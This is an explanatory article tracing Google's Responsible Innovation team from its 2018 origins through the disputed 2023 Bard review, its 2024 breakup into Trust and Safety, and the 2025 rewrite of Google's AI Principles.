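# The 2024 breakup of Google's Responsible Innovation team

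## What the team did and how its reviews worked

Google's Responsible Innovation team, or RESIN, checked the company's AI projects against its AI Principles, the rules for developing and using AI that it adopted in 2018. In January 2024 the team's founder, Jen Gennai, stepped down as director, and about 90% of the staff moved to Trust and Safety, the central Google organisation that fights abuse of the company's services and tests products for harmful content. These details come from *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, Digital Watch's summary of the Wired report that broke the story.

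### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The team grew out of a dispute over military work. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract letting the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse the following March.

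Later that month Google published the AI Principles. They set seven objectives for AI: to be socially beneficial, to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, to be built and tested for safety, to be accountable to people, to incorporate privacy design, to uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and to be available for uses that fit the other six. Google also listed four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

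- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies meant mainly to injure people or to help directly in injuring them
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose breaches widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

These limits left a good deal to interpretation. The entry on overall harm is really a balancing test, since Google allowed itself to proceed where benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks. The one on surveillance depends on what the accepted norms are, and in 2022 the company was still piloting a framework for deciding that. Google also said that it would go on working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Somebody had to work out what the wording meant for a given product. (Google removed the pledges on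 weapons and surveillance from its public website in February 2025, as Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports, but they were in force for every review described below.)

Drafting of Google's AI principles began before the open revolt of 2018, although the protests are usually said to have led to the principles and the team. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the first work on an ethical charter to 2017, and in an interview with Jana (2022) in *Lift as you lead*, Gennai said she joined the group that wrote it that same year. The revolt may still have affected the pace of the drafting or the clause on weapons.

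Gennai founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 with half a dozen full-time employees, drawn from specialists around the company. She had previously led user research in Trust and Safety and set up the team that tested products for fairness, according to *Jen Gennai*, a short official Google biography. The 2024 transfer therefore moved most of her staff to Trust and Safety, where she had worked before.

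### Three tiers

In December 2018 Google announced a review structure with three groups. The responsible innovation team handled daily operations and made the initial assessments. It included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, policy and privacy advisers and lawyers, some part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided technical and practical knowledge case by case. A council of senior executives decided the hardest questions and any that affected several products.

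The groups did not have equal power. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), the senior experts had the authority to make launch decisions. The executive council, which Google later called the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), could order large changes to a project or stop it.

By 2021 Google described the tiers differently, with product teams and their own privacy and user-experience specialists at the bottom. The Responsible Innovation team was in the middle alongside other review bodies, the council remained at the top, and there was no longer a separate tier of senior experts. That year the council decided that research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch such a model without a full AI Principles review. This decision is relevant to the disputed review of the Bard chatbot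 in 2023.

Reviewers used past decisions as precedents. An early case concerned a paper on text-to-speech software that could adapt to new voices with little data. Reviewers thought the software could help people who had lost their speech but could also be used to fake voices. They let the researchers publish, partly because the method needed better recordings than anyone could scrape from the internet, but Google did not release the code or models. Several similar projects later went to the executive council, which made that restriction a company-wide policy, as Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) records.

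Google had also promised an external advisory group in the December 2018 announcement. In the cases it later published, outsiders appear as consultants on individual projects.

### One project, from request to decision

Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) contains the fullest description of a review. A hypothetical feature that captions the photos in a phone's library can illustrate the process.

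Developers started at the central team's internal website, which held case studies and took requests for review. They could bring early questions to office hours or ask ProFair, a group within the central team, to test products for bias. Before launch, they could request a formal review. In principle, any employee could request one. The central team also monitored new research, products and customer deals for riskier projects that should be reviewed, even if no one had asked.

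Reviewers next used a taxonomy of harms to work out what could go wrong. Google said the taxonomy drew on a systematic survey of research and on hundreds of analyses from earlier reviews. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) closely matches that description. It surveyed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms it found into five types. Eight of its eleven authors worked at Google. The table condenses the paper's definitions and adds invented examples.

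| Type of harm | Meaning | How the caption feature might cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | The system reproduces beliefs that rank social groups unjustly | It captions a woman in a white coat "nurse" and a man in the same coat "doctor" |
| Allocative | The system withholds opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | An employer runs applicants' pictures through it and rejects some because of the captions |
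| Quality of service | The system performs worse for some groups | Captions are vaguer for people with darker skin |
| Interpersonal | The technology damages relations between people or communities | A stalker searches captions to find out where someone spends time |
| Societal | The system makes society more unequal or less stable | False captions on news pictures spread as fact |

A list like this helps a reviewer who knows little about the subject. But Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that people who work from a list may stop looking for harms that aren't on it.

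The risk assessment came after that. Google defined risk as a function of the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency:

risk = magnitude × likelihood × frequency

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards take effect. The 2022 description gives no scales or units, so every number in the following example is made up. Magnitude runs from 1 to 100. Frequency is the number of risky situations per 1,000 photographs, and likelihood is the chance that the feature does the harm in such a situation.

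Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 photographs show people, and that one in a thousand of those gets a demeaning label. Google's photo software once made this kind of error when it labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*). If the harm has a magnitude of 30, its inherent risk is 30 × 0.001 × 500 = 15. Suppose also that 200 of the photographs show people with darker skin, and that 5% of those get a caption too vague to be useful. If that harm has a magnitude of 2, its inherent risk is 2 × 0.05 × 200 = 20.

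The mild, common harm outranks the grave, rare one. If the reviewer had given the demeaning label a magnitude of 60, its score would have been 30 and the order would have flipped. Most of the disagreement in such an assessment is likely to be about the magnitude, and multiplying it by the likelihood doesn't resolve that disagreement. A filter that catches nine demeaning labels in ten would lower the likelihood to 0.0001 and the remaining risk to 1.5, while the inherent risk would stay at 15. Keeping both figures shows how much depends on the filter working.

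Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching. Google gave the example of software that helps doctors diagnose disease, where reviewers must weigh concerns about fairness or privacy against the harm to patients who would otherwise go without it.

The reviewers then suggested mitigations. For the caption feature, these might be the filter, more varied training pictures, and a model card (a short public document that describes how a model performs and where it fails). The review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a broader rework. Most projects got approval on condition that the developers applied the reviewers' suggestions.

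Google's descriptions vary on whether the team could stop a launch. In the 2022 report, reviewers "provide launch guidance". *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a Google post from the same year, adds "non-approval" to the possible results. In *The AI Principles Review Process*, a one-page Google summary, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application. The executive council clearly had the power to halt a project, but it is unclear from these documents what happened when a product's managers disagreed with the reviewers and wanted to go ahead.

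### Three reviews and their results

The Google Translate team brought an uncomplicated case that nobody had much reason to resist. Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, so a program that translates one sentence at a time into English has to guess between "he" and "she". To measure how often translation models guess wrong, the researchers had assembled Wikipedia biographies, in which the person's gender is known. They requested both a review and fairness testing themselves. Reviewers examined the choice of Wikipedia as a source, the balance between women and men, the shortage of biographies of non-binary people, and the spread of names across 90 nations. They recommended a data card, the equivalent of a model card for a dataset, and Google released the Translated Wikipedia Biographies dataset to the public. Using it, the researchers found that models that take in the surrounding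 sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than older ones. The reduction came from the models themselves, while the review contributed scrutiny and documentation.

Imagen, which generates pictures from a written description, was a harder case. Reviewers foresaw deepfakes, violent and pornographic images, and stereotypes, and Google at first blocked the model from producing images of people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried it complained, especially since rival products could draw people. Researchers then generated 20,000 images of human faces and found that existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow people as long as no face looked like a photograph.

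In small internal assessments, Google's image generator Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google cited these findings when it decided not to release Imagen to the public at that time. Its position changed within a year. By 2023, after weighing the risk of deepfakes against the uses for small businesses and creators, the company had decided to offer photorealistic images of people, subject to strict testing and filters.

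The earliest and best-known refusal came in 2018, when Google declined to sell a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let outside developers build face recognition into their own products, until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services to other companies, then developed a narrower tool that recognises only celebrities, for media companies that want to index their archives. BSR, a nonprofit that advises businesses on human rights, assessed the tool and warned that customers might use it for surveillance. Google subsequently restricted the tool to vetted customers, barred them from adding faces, and let celebrities opt out.

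The proposal to hold back the API came from a product review within Google Cloud, the division that stood to make money from the product, and the executive council affirmed it. Holding back the API was the company's most prominent act of restraint.

### Reviewers inside the product areas

Cloud had two committees, nicknamed Iced Tea and Lemonaid. Iced Tea examined general tools that many customers might use, while Lemonaid examined custom systems that a single customer had requested. In September 2020 a financial firm wanted help deciding whom to lend to. Cloud expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, according to Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters story. Lemonaid voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination, and it halted all such deals until Google could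 solve the problem. The committee also turned down software that would have judged callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, Kahn reports.

Accounts of its membership differ. In the same year, Reuters described about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while Google described four senior executives who all had to agree.

Google then set up reviews for other product areas, creating a Health Ethics Committee in 2020, with members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law and business, and a separate process for consumer hardware in 2022. Well before the breakup, therefore, Google combined central review, by a team that serves the whole company and does not report to the people it reviews, with something close to embedded review, by people who work inside the product team and answer to its managers. Central reviewers took part in Cloud's process to keep decisions consistent,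 and decisions made at the top could prompt reviews lower down. After the ATRC held back new services that read emotions from faces, Iced Tea reopened the case of one that Google had been selling since 2015.

Critics doubted both kinds. Rights activists told Reuters that no committee inside a company can be truly independent, and Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe argued for outside oversight. The credit-scoring case is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since a Cloud committee turned down business that Cloud wanted. But the case comes from Google's own account, and a company has little reason to publicise deals its reviewers wrongly approved.

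### Growth, compliance and the question of who had to ask

Google counted more than 100 reviews by December 2018, "hundreds" in 2022, and more than 500 in 2023, which was more than double the previous year's total. Most of the 2023 reviews concerned generative AI. In 2022 Google also wrote of "thousands" of reviews since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with a few hundred a year unless it includes informal consultations or the work of the product committees.

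During 2022 Google expanded the team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which oversees compliance across the company. Google said it did this for "more centralized governance across all Google product areas" and called the move a sign that its governance was maturing. The new risk assessment borrowed from the compliance office's methods, and Google had designed it with coming American and European regulation in mind. The ethics review had begun as a response to employees' objections, but it was becoming part of how Google managed legal and business risk.

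It is less clear how many projects had to go through review. According to Digital Watch, most teams did not have to consult RESIN, though Gennai stressed the value of consulting the team early. Up to 2022, Google likewise wrote that teams "can request" a review and that employees "are encouraged" to engage with the process. But Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states, "We conduct AI Principles reviews for all generative AI projects".

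Both statements can be true. Many teams at Google were not building generative AI, and the council had required a full review for large language models since 2021. The meaning of "review" may also have widened. By 2023, to handle the volume, Google was checking early product designs through a company-wide pre-launch process that covered legal requirements and technical standards as well as the AI Principles. Such a check might not involve the weeks of argument that the credit-scoring proposal received. The total of 500 is not enough to settle the question without a count of the generative AI projects under way that year.

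## The disputed review of the Bard chatbot in 2023

Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public on 21 March 2023. Bard ran on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which, according to Google, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews by the end of 2022. All eleven seem to have taken place before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, since Google had given the same figure in a July statement that appears in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*.

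Google said it was being careful with LaMDA because of concerns about fairness, factual accuracy and anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in a machine. The firing in Engadget's headline suggests that anthropomorphism was a practical problem, since one of Google's own researchers had come to believe that the model was sentient. Some launches needed several reviews, including AI Test Kitchen, an app where outsiders could try experimental uses of LaMDA, so the figure of eleven doesn't show that anyone had assessed LaMDA as an open-ended chatbot for the general public.

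Google announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020. Three unnamed people told the New York Times that the company had judged it too risky to release. In 2021, the executive council decided to require a full AI Principles review before any launch of a large language model.

### Pressure after ChatGPT

ChatGPT looked like a threat to Google's search business, which was worth $149 billion. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023, in a story reprinted by Deccan Herald, that the company's executive council had met to discuss its AI plans less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. According to an internal slide presentation that the story drew on, Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products that year.

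The slides also described a fast-track review process that Google had set up, called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who checked technology for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly. Google would also find ways for AI teams to review their own work, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, according to the version of the story in Khaleej Times. For a planned demonstration of search with chatbot features, it would prioritize accuracy, safety and getting rid of misinformation, but for other products it would only try to curb problems such as toxic output, not prevent them.

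Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer and president of global affairs, took the message to the council. Gennai was at the meeting and later described it to her staff. The New York Times reviewed a recording of her description for an article available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. By her account, Walker told the executives that this was "the company priority", asked what their concerns were, and said, "Let's get in line." He wanted them to fast-track AI projects, though some replied that they would maintain safety standards. The recording of a named participant is stronger evidence than most press reporting on the Bard review, which comes from anonymous sources.

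Gennai also prepared her own team for compromises. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation available in Insurance Journal, reports that at a meeting in December 2022 she discussed the scores Google used to measure whether its products were ready for release. Child safety still required 100%, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. She thus accepted a lower standard for bias, but the later objections to Bard were mainly about false and dangerous answers.

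Employees well outside the ethics staff raised those objections too. In February Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours helping to improve Bard, according to Search Engine Land's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. In screenshots of internal discussions that Bloomberg saw, one tester complained that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another wrote that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Another person called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

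### Two accounts of the March evaluation

In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. The Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the process, reported that the reviewers recommended blocking its release because they thought it was not ready despite its safeguards. The team had already documented concerns that chatbots in general could state falsehoods, hurt users who became emotionally attached to them, and enable mass harassment online. According to the same two people, Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

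Gennai disputed this in an email to the newspaper. She said that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' role to weigh in on whether to proceed. She also said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration".

Bloomberg gave a shorter account later in April, citing people familiar with the matter without giving their names or number. They said that Gennai had overruled an evaluation in which members of her team said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai answered that the decision was not hers alone. She said that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the longer list to senior product, research and business leaders. They "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch", with continued training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

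The Times and Bloomberg both reported that members of the team thought Bard wasn't ready, and Gennai confirmed that she changed their analysis before it went to senior leaders. The Times reported that she edited the reviewers' advice, while Bloomberg's word "overruled" suggests that she decided the matter herself. Her statement that senior leaders made the decision fits the Times account better, and Bloomberg printed nothing that contradicts it. The difference may be small in practice, because the leaders had no recommendation to overrule if it was no longer in the document.

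The two reports may also share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. Neither newspaper published the evaluation or Gennai's edited version.

In the replies that the newspapers printed, Gennai does not deny removing the recommendation, but gives a reason why it did not belong in the review. The main disagreement is over how severe the risks were, and both sides could be partly right. Suppose, in an invented example, that the reviewers had listed two harms and scored them 40 and 30, and the edited version listed four, scored 20, 15, 10 and 5. The list would be twice as long, but the total score would have fallen from 70 to 50. Gennai's claim that she had added risks and her critics' claim that she had played them down would both be true. Whether the lower scores were justified would depend on whether the reviewers' assumptions were inaccurate,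 which nobody can check without both documents.

### What changed in Bard

Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. According to Google's launch announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), access began with people in the United States and the United Kingdom who signed up. The company capped the number of exchanges in a conversation and warned users in a pop-up notice that Bard would not always be right. The announcement included an example of an error, a list of houseplants in which Bard got a scientific name wrong.

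Google and the reviewers agreed that Bard made mistakes but disagreed about whether Google could still release it with a warning and a sign-up page. A warning is a reasonable safeguard against a wrong plant name, but it does much less to protect someone who follows bad diving advice.

Other changes dealt with anthropomorphism. Before the release, hundreds of employees volunteered to try to make Bard break Google's policies. Testing also turned up answers that could seem human, so Google restricted Bard's use of "I" statements, according to its mid-2023 update, *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI*. The update lists preventing personification as one purpose of the cap on exchanges. In the launch announcement, Google had said only that the cap would help keep conversations helpful and on topic. By the end of the year, Google described limits on Bard using personal pronouns for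 itself or claiming, explicitly or implicitly, to be human.

The pronoun limit was either partial or introduced after the launch. In February, Google had told employees rewriting Bard's answers to respond in the first person. In an article published by Fortune (2023), a reporter who tried the chatbot in the week after its release got answers such as "I think HAL is a cautionary tale".

It is unclear how much of this the Responsible Innovation team achieved. The safeguards match its concerns fairly well, since limits on human-sounding language address emotional attachment. But Google credits the pronoun limit to testing, and no public document connects it to the March evaluation. According to the mid-2023 update, Google bases its prohibited-use policies partly on harms identified in its ethics reviews. This is a more direct link, although it is described there as a general practice, not one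 specific to Bard.

There is also some evidence that the precautions worked. The reporter found Bard tamer than Microsoft's Bing chatbot and saw none of the disturbing behaviour that other journalists had seen from Bing. Some Google employees also told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its competitors. However, one reporter's conversation is a small sample, and it tested Bard's manner more than the accuracy of its advice.

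### Who could recommend, edit and decide

In 2023, it was unclear whether a product like Bard had to go through an ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg that reviews of products and features were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud. Gennai's team did have a mandatory review for research on sensitive topics such as biometrics and children. The employees' account is hard to reconcile with the council's 2021 rule on language models, unless they were describing ordinary products or the rule had lapsed in practice. Bard did get a review, and the dispute was over how much the reviewers were allowed to say in it.

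Reviewers normally gave "launch guidance", so their job included giving a view on whether a product should launch. Gennai maintained that an experiment was different, but Google's 2022 description of launch guidance mentions no such exception. Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the shortcomings of anything they called an "experiment". If both accounts are right, the label lowered the public's expectations and narrowed what reviewers could recommend. The label had some basis, since a capped service with fewer users has fewer chances to cause harm. But it's hard to see why a launch's small size should stop reviewers from advising against it.

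Gennai had reasonable grounds for editing the document, but they did not require her to remove the recommendation, if that is what she did. A director answers for her team's work, and two reviewers can be wrong. Separating the assessment of risks from the decision can also make sense, because executives have to weigh benefits that reviewers may not know about. But executives would learn from a recommendation to block, and not from a list of risks, that the people who studied the product most closely thought its safeguards were inadequate. Gennai could have passed on the recommendation with a note explaining why she disagreed.

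The decision was up to the senior leaders. She didn't say in her statement whether they were the executive council or another group, and neither newspaper reported whether the leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. They may have heard about the opposition anyway, since many employees had seen the message against Bard, but a complaint on an internal message board is easier to dismiss than a formal finding from the team in charge of reviews.

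The recommendation might well have failed even if it had been left unchanged, since Walker had already told the council what the company wanted. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products had instructions not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied the AI Principles.

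Reviewers were also in a weaker position than academic researchers when someone above them wanted changes. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor who worked part-time at Google, wrote a paper arguing that the largest AI models carry unusual privacy and security risks. The Google staff who reviewed the paper asked for substantial changes, but he refused and released it through the École Polytechnique instead. Reviewers who write an internal risk evaluation cannot publish it elsewhere. If they disagree with an edit, they can accept it, complain internally or talk to a journalist, and the public learned of the dispute over Bard through anonymous sources.

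Microsoft's experience suggests that reviewers outside a central team can face these difficulties too. In October 2022 the company moved most members of its Ethics and Society team to other groups, according to four people familiar with the team. The few who remained joined the daily meetings of the group building the Bing chatbot, so they were much closer to the product than Google's reviewers were to Bard. After Microsoft released the chatbot in February 2023, the team was still documenting concerns that users might come to depend on it, believe its errors or mistake it for a human. Microsoft laid the team off in mid-March, about a week before Bard's release, though it said that hundreds of other employees continued to work on ethics.

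## The January 2024 split and what became of the reviews

In January 2024, ten months after Bard's release, Google broke up the team of about 30 people that had reviewed it. Gennai stepped down that month, and Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, left and became a director of responsible AI products at Salesforce. Roughly 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety and 10% stayed where they were, according to Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. There were no reports of layoffs.

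Chen and Digital Watch both summarise the same Wired report, so Wired is the only original source for the points on which they agree. In April 2024 Sundar Pichai confirmed the outline, telling employees that Google had "recently moved other responsibility teams into our central Trust and Safety team". He did not name the Responsible Innovation team or give any numbers, so the figures of 30 people and 90% rest on Wired's reporting.

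Nobody explained who would run the AI Principles reviews. Brian Gabriel, a Google spokesperson, defended the change but declined to say how the company would handle the team's work, and Chen reports that employees did not know either. It is unclear what the three people who stayed were supposed to do, or why Gennai left. She did not respond to requests for comment, and Tangdall declined to comment. Chen writes that Gennai's departure prompted Google to divide the team, but the plan to divide it could have prompted her to leave.

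Most of the staff moved from one central function to another, and both belonged to global affairs, the division Kent Walker led when he told executives to "get in line" behind the company's AI launches. Neither summary reports that anyone moved into a product team, though headlines about a split can suggest that. On paper, the reviewers were about as far from the product managers as before.

Hundreds of other people at Google worked on AI oversight, so the company still had other safeguards. But the Responsible Innovation team was the most prominent, its remit covered all of Google's core services, and it had changed little in earlier reorganisations.

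### Google's reasons

Gabriel said the move would strengthen responsible AI work and extend it across the company by bringing it into Google's established trust and safety efforts. The team was small for its workload. If its roughly 30 members had done all of the 500-plus reviews in 2023 and shared them equally, each would have handled about 17, or one every three weeks.

The plan to spread the work probably predates Gennai's departure. In its progress report for 2023, Google said it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles operations "across different functions". It was also bringing AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the system a large company uses to track its legal, financial and operational risks together. Google expected this to provide "a foundation for first-line reviews of AI-related issues".

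Risk managers usually call the business unit that creates a risk the first line of defence, specialist risk staff the second, and auditors the third. If Google used the term in this sense, product teams would make the first check themselves, and central experts would concentrate on cases that needed more attention. Some of the review work would then shift towards the product teams, although the reviewers themselves had not moved there.

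Before the split, Google was already training employees outside the team to recognize and address ethical risks. In 2023 it offered self-service guides to common risks and their remedies, and "boot camps" where employees held mock ethics reviews. About 1,800 people completed a new course on building AI products responsibly, and use of the internal AI Principles website more than doubled.

The work on Bard partly supports the choice of Trust and Safety, since it is reasonable to combine people who already test the same product. In an appendix on the December 2023 version of the chatbot, Google says that the AI Principles team, Trust and Safety, and the responsible AI teams tested its safeguards together, and that Trust and Safety checked that the rate of unsafe answers met the goals for launch.

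The appendix also gives Google's summary of the AI Principles review of Bard. The reviewers' recommendations led to more internal use and adversarial testing before the first release, and the safeguards included a reminder to double-check answers and a notice not to rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice. Google does not mention any recommendation to hold Bard back.

### The Gemini failure and the job cuts

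Trust and Safety soon had to deal with an emergency. In February 2024 Google suspended the image generator in Gemini (formerly Bard) because it sometimes declined to depict white people and added women or people of colour to pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope. In a memo to staff, Pichai called the app's biased responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, better launch processes and more testing (Albergotti, 2024, *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*).

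Albergotti attributes the failure to fine-tuning mistakes Google made while trying to reduce bias and rushing to release AI products. Google's earlier tests of Imagen had found the opposite fault, a tendency to draw people with lighter skin. He does not connect the errors to the breakup, and much of the tuning may have happened before the reviewers moved.

At the same time, Google was cutting jobs in trust and safety. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work* (2024), published on 1 March, reported that fewer than 10 people in a group of about 250 lost their jobs. The cuts did not affect those in the group working directly on Gemini. Google said the reorganisation would help it support its AI products and eventually add more trust and safety roles. Bloomberg does not say whether any former members of the Responsible Innovation team were in the group or lost their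 jobs.

The number of jobs was small, but the workload was a bigger problem. A manager asked for volunteers to stand by over the weekend to quickly test Gemini on high-priority topics, and one person told Bloomberg that the wider trust and safety team had an overwhelming amount to do. Staff who worked on AI safety and accuracy had also struggled with low morale over the previous year. A department in this position may find it hard to protect time for slow reviews of products that have not yet caused trouble.

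### Pichai's April memo and the employees' worries

The promised structural changes came in April, when Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". These were different teams from the one Gennai had led. Google was also moving Research's model-building teams to DeepMind, so the responsible AI staff were following the people whose models they studied.

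Pichai said these moves and the earlier transfers to Trust and Safety would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level" and strengthen the feedback loop between models, products and users. Google was also investing more in testing and was standardising the requirements that AI features had to meet before launch. He presented the wider reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and work faster.

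Clearer accountability would have helped in the Bard dispute, where it was hard to tell who had decided what. But Pichai did not say who could now stop a launch, or whether a director could still remove a reviewer's recommendation.

Since January, when Pichai had just put developing AI responsibly first among Google's priorities for 2024, employees had doubted that the company could keep that promise. Google's reasons do not fully answer those doubts. More testers can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous diving advice, but an AI Principles review also had to consider whether Google should offer a product at all. Even if the facial recognition API that Google held back in 2018 had identified every face correctly, it could still have been a bad thing to sell because of what customers could do with it.

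Trust and Safety could take on such questions because its staff already tried to predict how people would misuse Google's AI products, and most of the Responsible Innovation team had now joined them. The worry was that they might no longer have the time and authority to say no.

Pichai ended the memo by telling employees that Google was not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Google had created the review system partly because of such a fight, over Project Maven.

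### From individual advice to standard requirements

*End-to-end responsibility*, published in May 2024, is Google's first long account of its AI governance after the split. Laurie Richardson, the vice president in charge of Trust and Safety, signed the foreword. The paper repeats Pichai's reasons for the reorganisation almost word for word.

Some of the old reviewers' methods survived. Google confirms that the taxonomy of harms by Shelby and colleagues informed its pre-launch risk assessments. Assessors reviewed a model first and then each product that used it, since the risks could differ. A few product areas, such as Google Cloud, kept their own specialised launch reviews.

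The safeguards from the Bard review, such as the reminder to double-check answers, reappear on a list of "common product mitigations" for large language models. Advice that reviewers once gave to the developers of one product had become standard practice. This saves time, because the next team can add the reminder without waiting for a review. However, a list of mitigations is written on the assumption that the product will launch, and teams cannot use it to determine when the safeguards are not good enough.

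By February 2025 Google had a fuller system of requirements. Model requirements covered performance, documentation, the filtering of training data, and compliance with Google's policies. Application requirements depended on the product, its capabilities and its users. For example, an application that generated pictures or video had to include a reliable way to mark its output as AI-generated, and one for children might need parental controls. Google used an initial risk assessment to identify applications whose risks were great or new enough to need specialised testing.

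In 2022, developers of the invented photo-captioning feature described earlier could have asked the Responsible Innovation team for a review and received advice written for them. Under the 2025 system, they would start with a set of requirements for applications of that kind, run the tests, and get specialised attention if the initial assessment found something unusual. A demeaning label for a person in a photograph is a familiar risk, so a standard test could catch it. A standard test is less likely to catch a harm nobody has seen before, and the system depends on the initial assessment to spot those cases.

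### The rewritten AI Principles

As well as changing the reviews, Google announced new AI Principles on 4 February 2025 in *Responsible AI*, a post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The new principles replaced the seven objectives of 2018 with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

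Google dropped its list of four applications it would not pursue, as SiliconANGLE (2025) also reported. The progress report for 2023 had still included the list. In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

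Manyika and Hassabis argued that AI had changed since 2018 from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used. Governments and international bodies had also published common frameworks that companies could follow. Manyika and Hassabis pointed to global competition as well, and wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together on AI that "supports national security". Quartz concluded that Google had changed its mind about building military AI, although the post does not announce any weapons project.

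Google kept the old list's balancing test for overall harm and its commitment to international law and human rights, and that commitment may still rule out some kinds of surveillance. The new wording has no equivalent to the pledge on weapons, which was the closest thing on the old list to a flat prohibition.

Suppose a defence ministry asks Google for software that chooses missile targets. Under the 2018 principles, a reviewer would reject the project once they established that its main purpose was to injure people or directly help to do so. Under the 2025 principles, the reviewer has to weigh the danger against the claimed benefits, such as deterrence or fewer civilian deaths. A senior executive who weighs them differently from the reviewer can approve the project without breaking any published rule. Google still has product policies and terms of use that forbid particular activities, but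 it can change those more quietly than it changed its principles.

### What Google reported about its reviews

Google announced the new principles together with its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), the company's first annual report since the split. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) followed a year later. The table compares both reports with the report for 2023.

| | Report for 2023 | February 2025 | February 2026 |
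|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory | None named | Laurie Richardson, Trust and Safety | Laurie Richardson, Trust and Safety |
| Number of AI Principles reviews | More than 500 in the year | Not given | Not given |
| Tests by the content red team | Not given | More than 150 exercises | More than 350 in 2025 alone |
| Examples of case studies | Bard, generative AI in Search, and Lookout, an app for blind people | AlphaFold 3, Gemma and NotebookLM | Gemini 3 and the AI agent in the Chrome browser |
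| Who approves launches | AI Principles reviewers approve projects or attach conditions, and senior managers oversee the process | Executive reviewers decide after seeing test results, risks and safeguards | A DeepMind forum approves models, while applications go through central risk reviews and other forums |

The number of reviews was a rough measure, but it gave outsiders some idea of how much reviewing Google did, and neither later report includes a substitute. The red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a system to find out how it fails, are not comparable to the reviews.

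Google still publishes case studies, but their emphasis has changed. In 2023 it explained how the developers of Lookout, an app that describes pictures aloud, dealt with gender. Saying whether a person looked like a man or a woman could help a blind user, but it could also misdescribe the person. The developers left gender out of the captions and let the app guess if a user asked, after testing this approach with blind and non-binary people. The 2025 case study of NotebookLM, an AI research assistant, is mostly about the stages of the tool's release: internal tests, 50 outside testers who kept diaries, a waiting list in the United States, and then expansion to more than 200 countries and territories.

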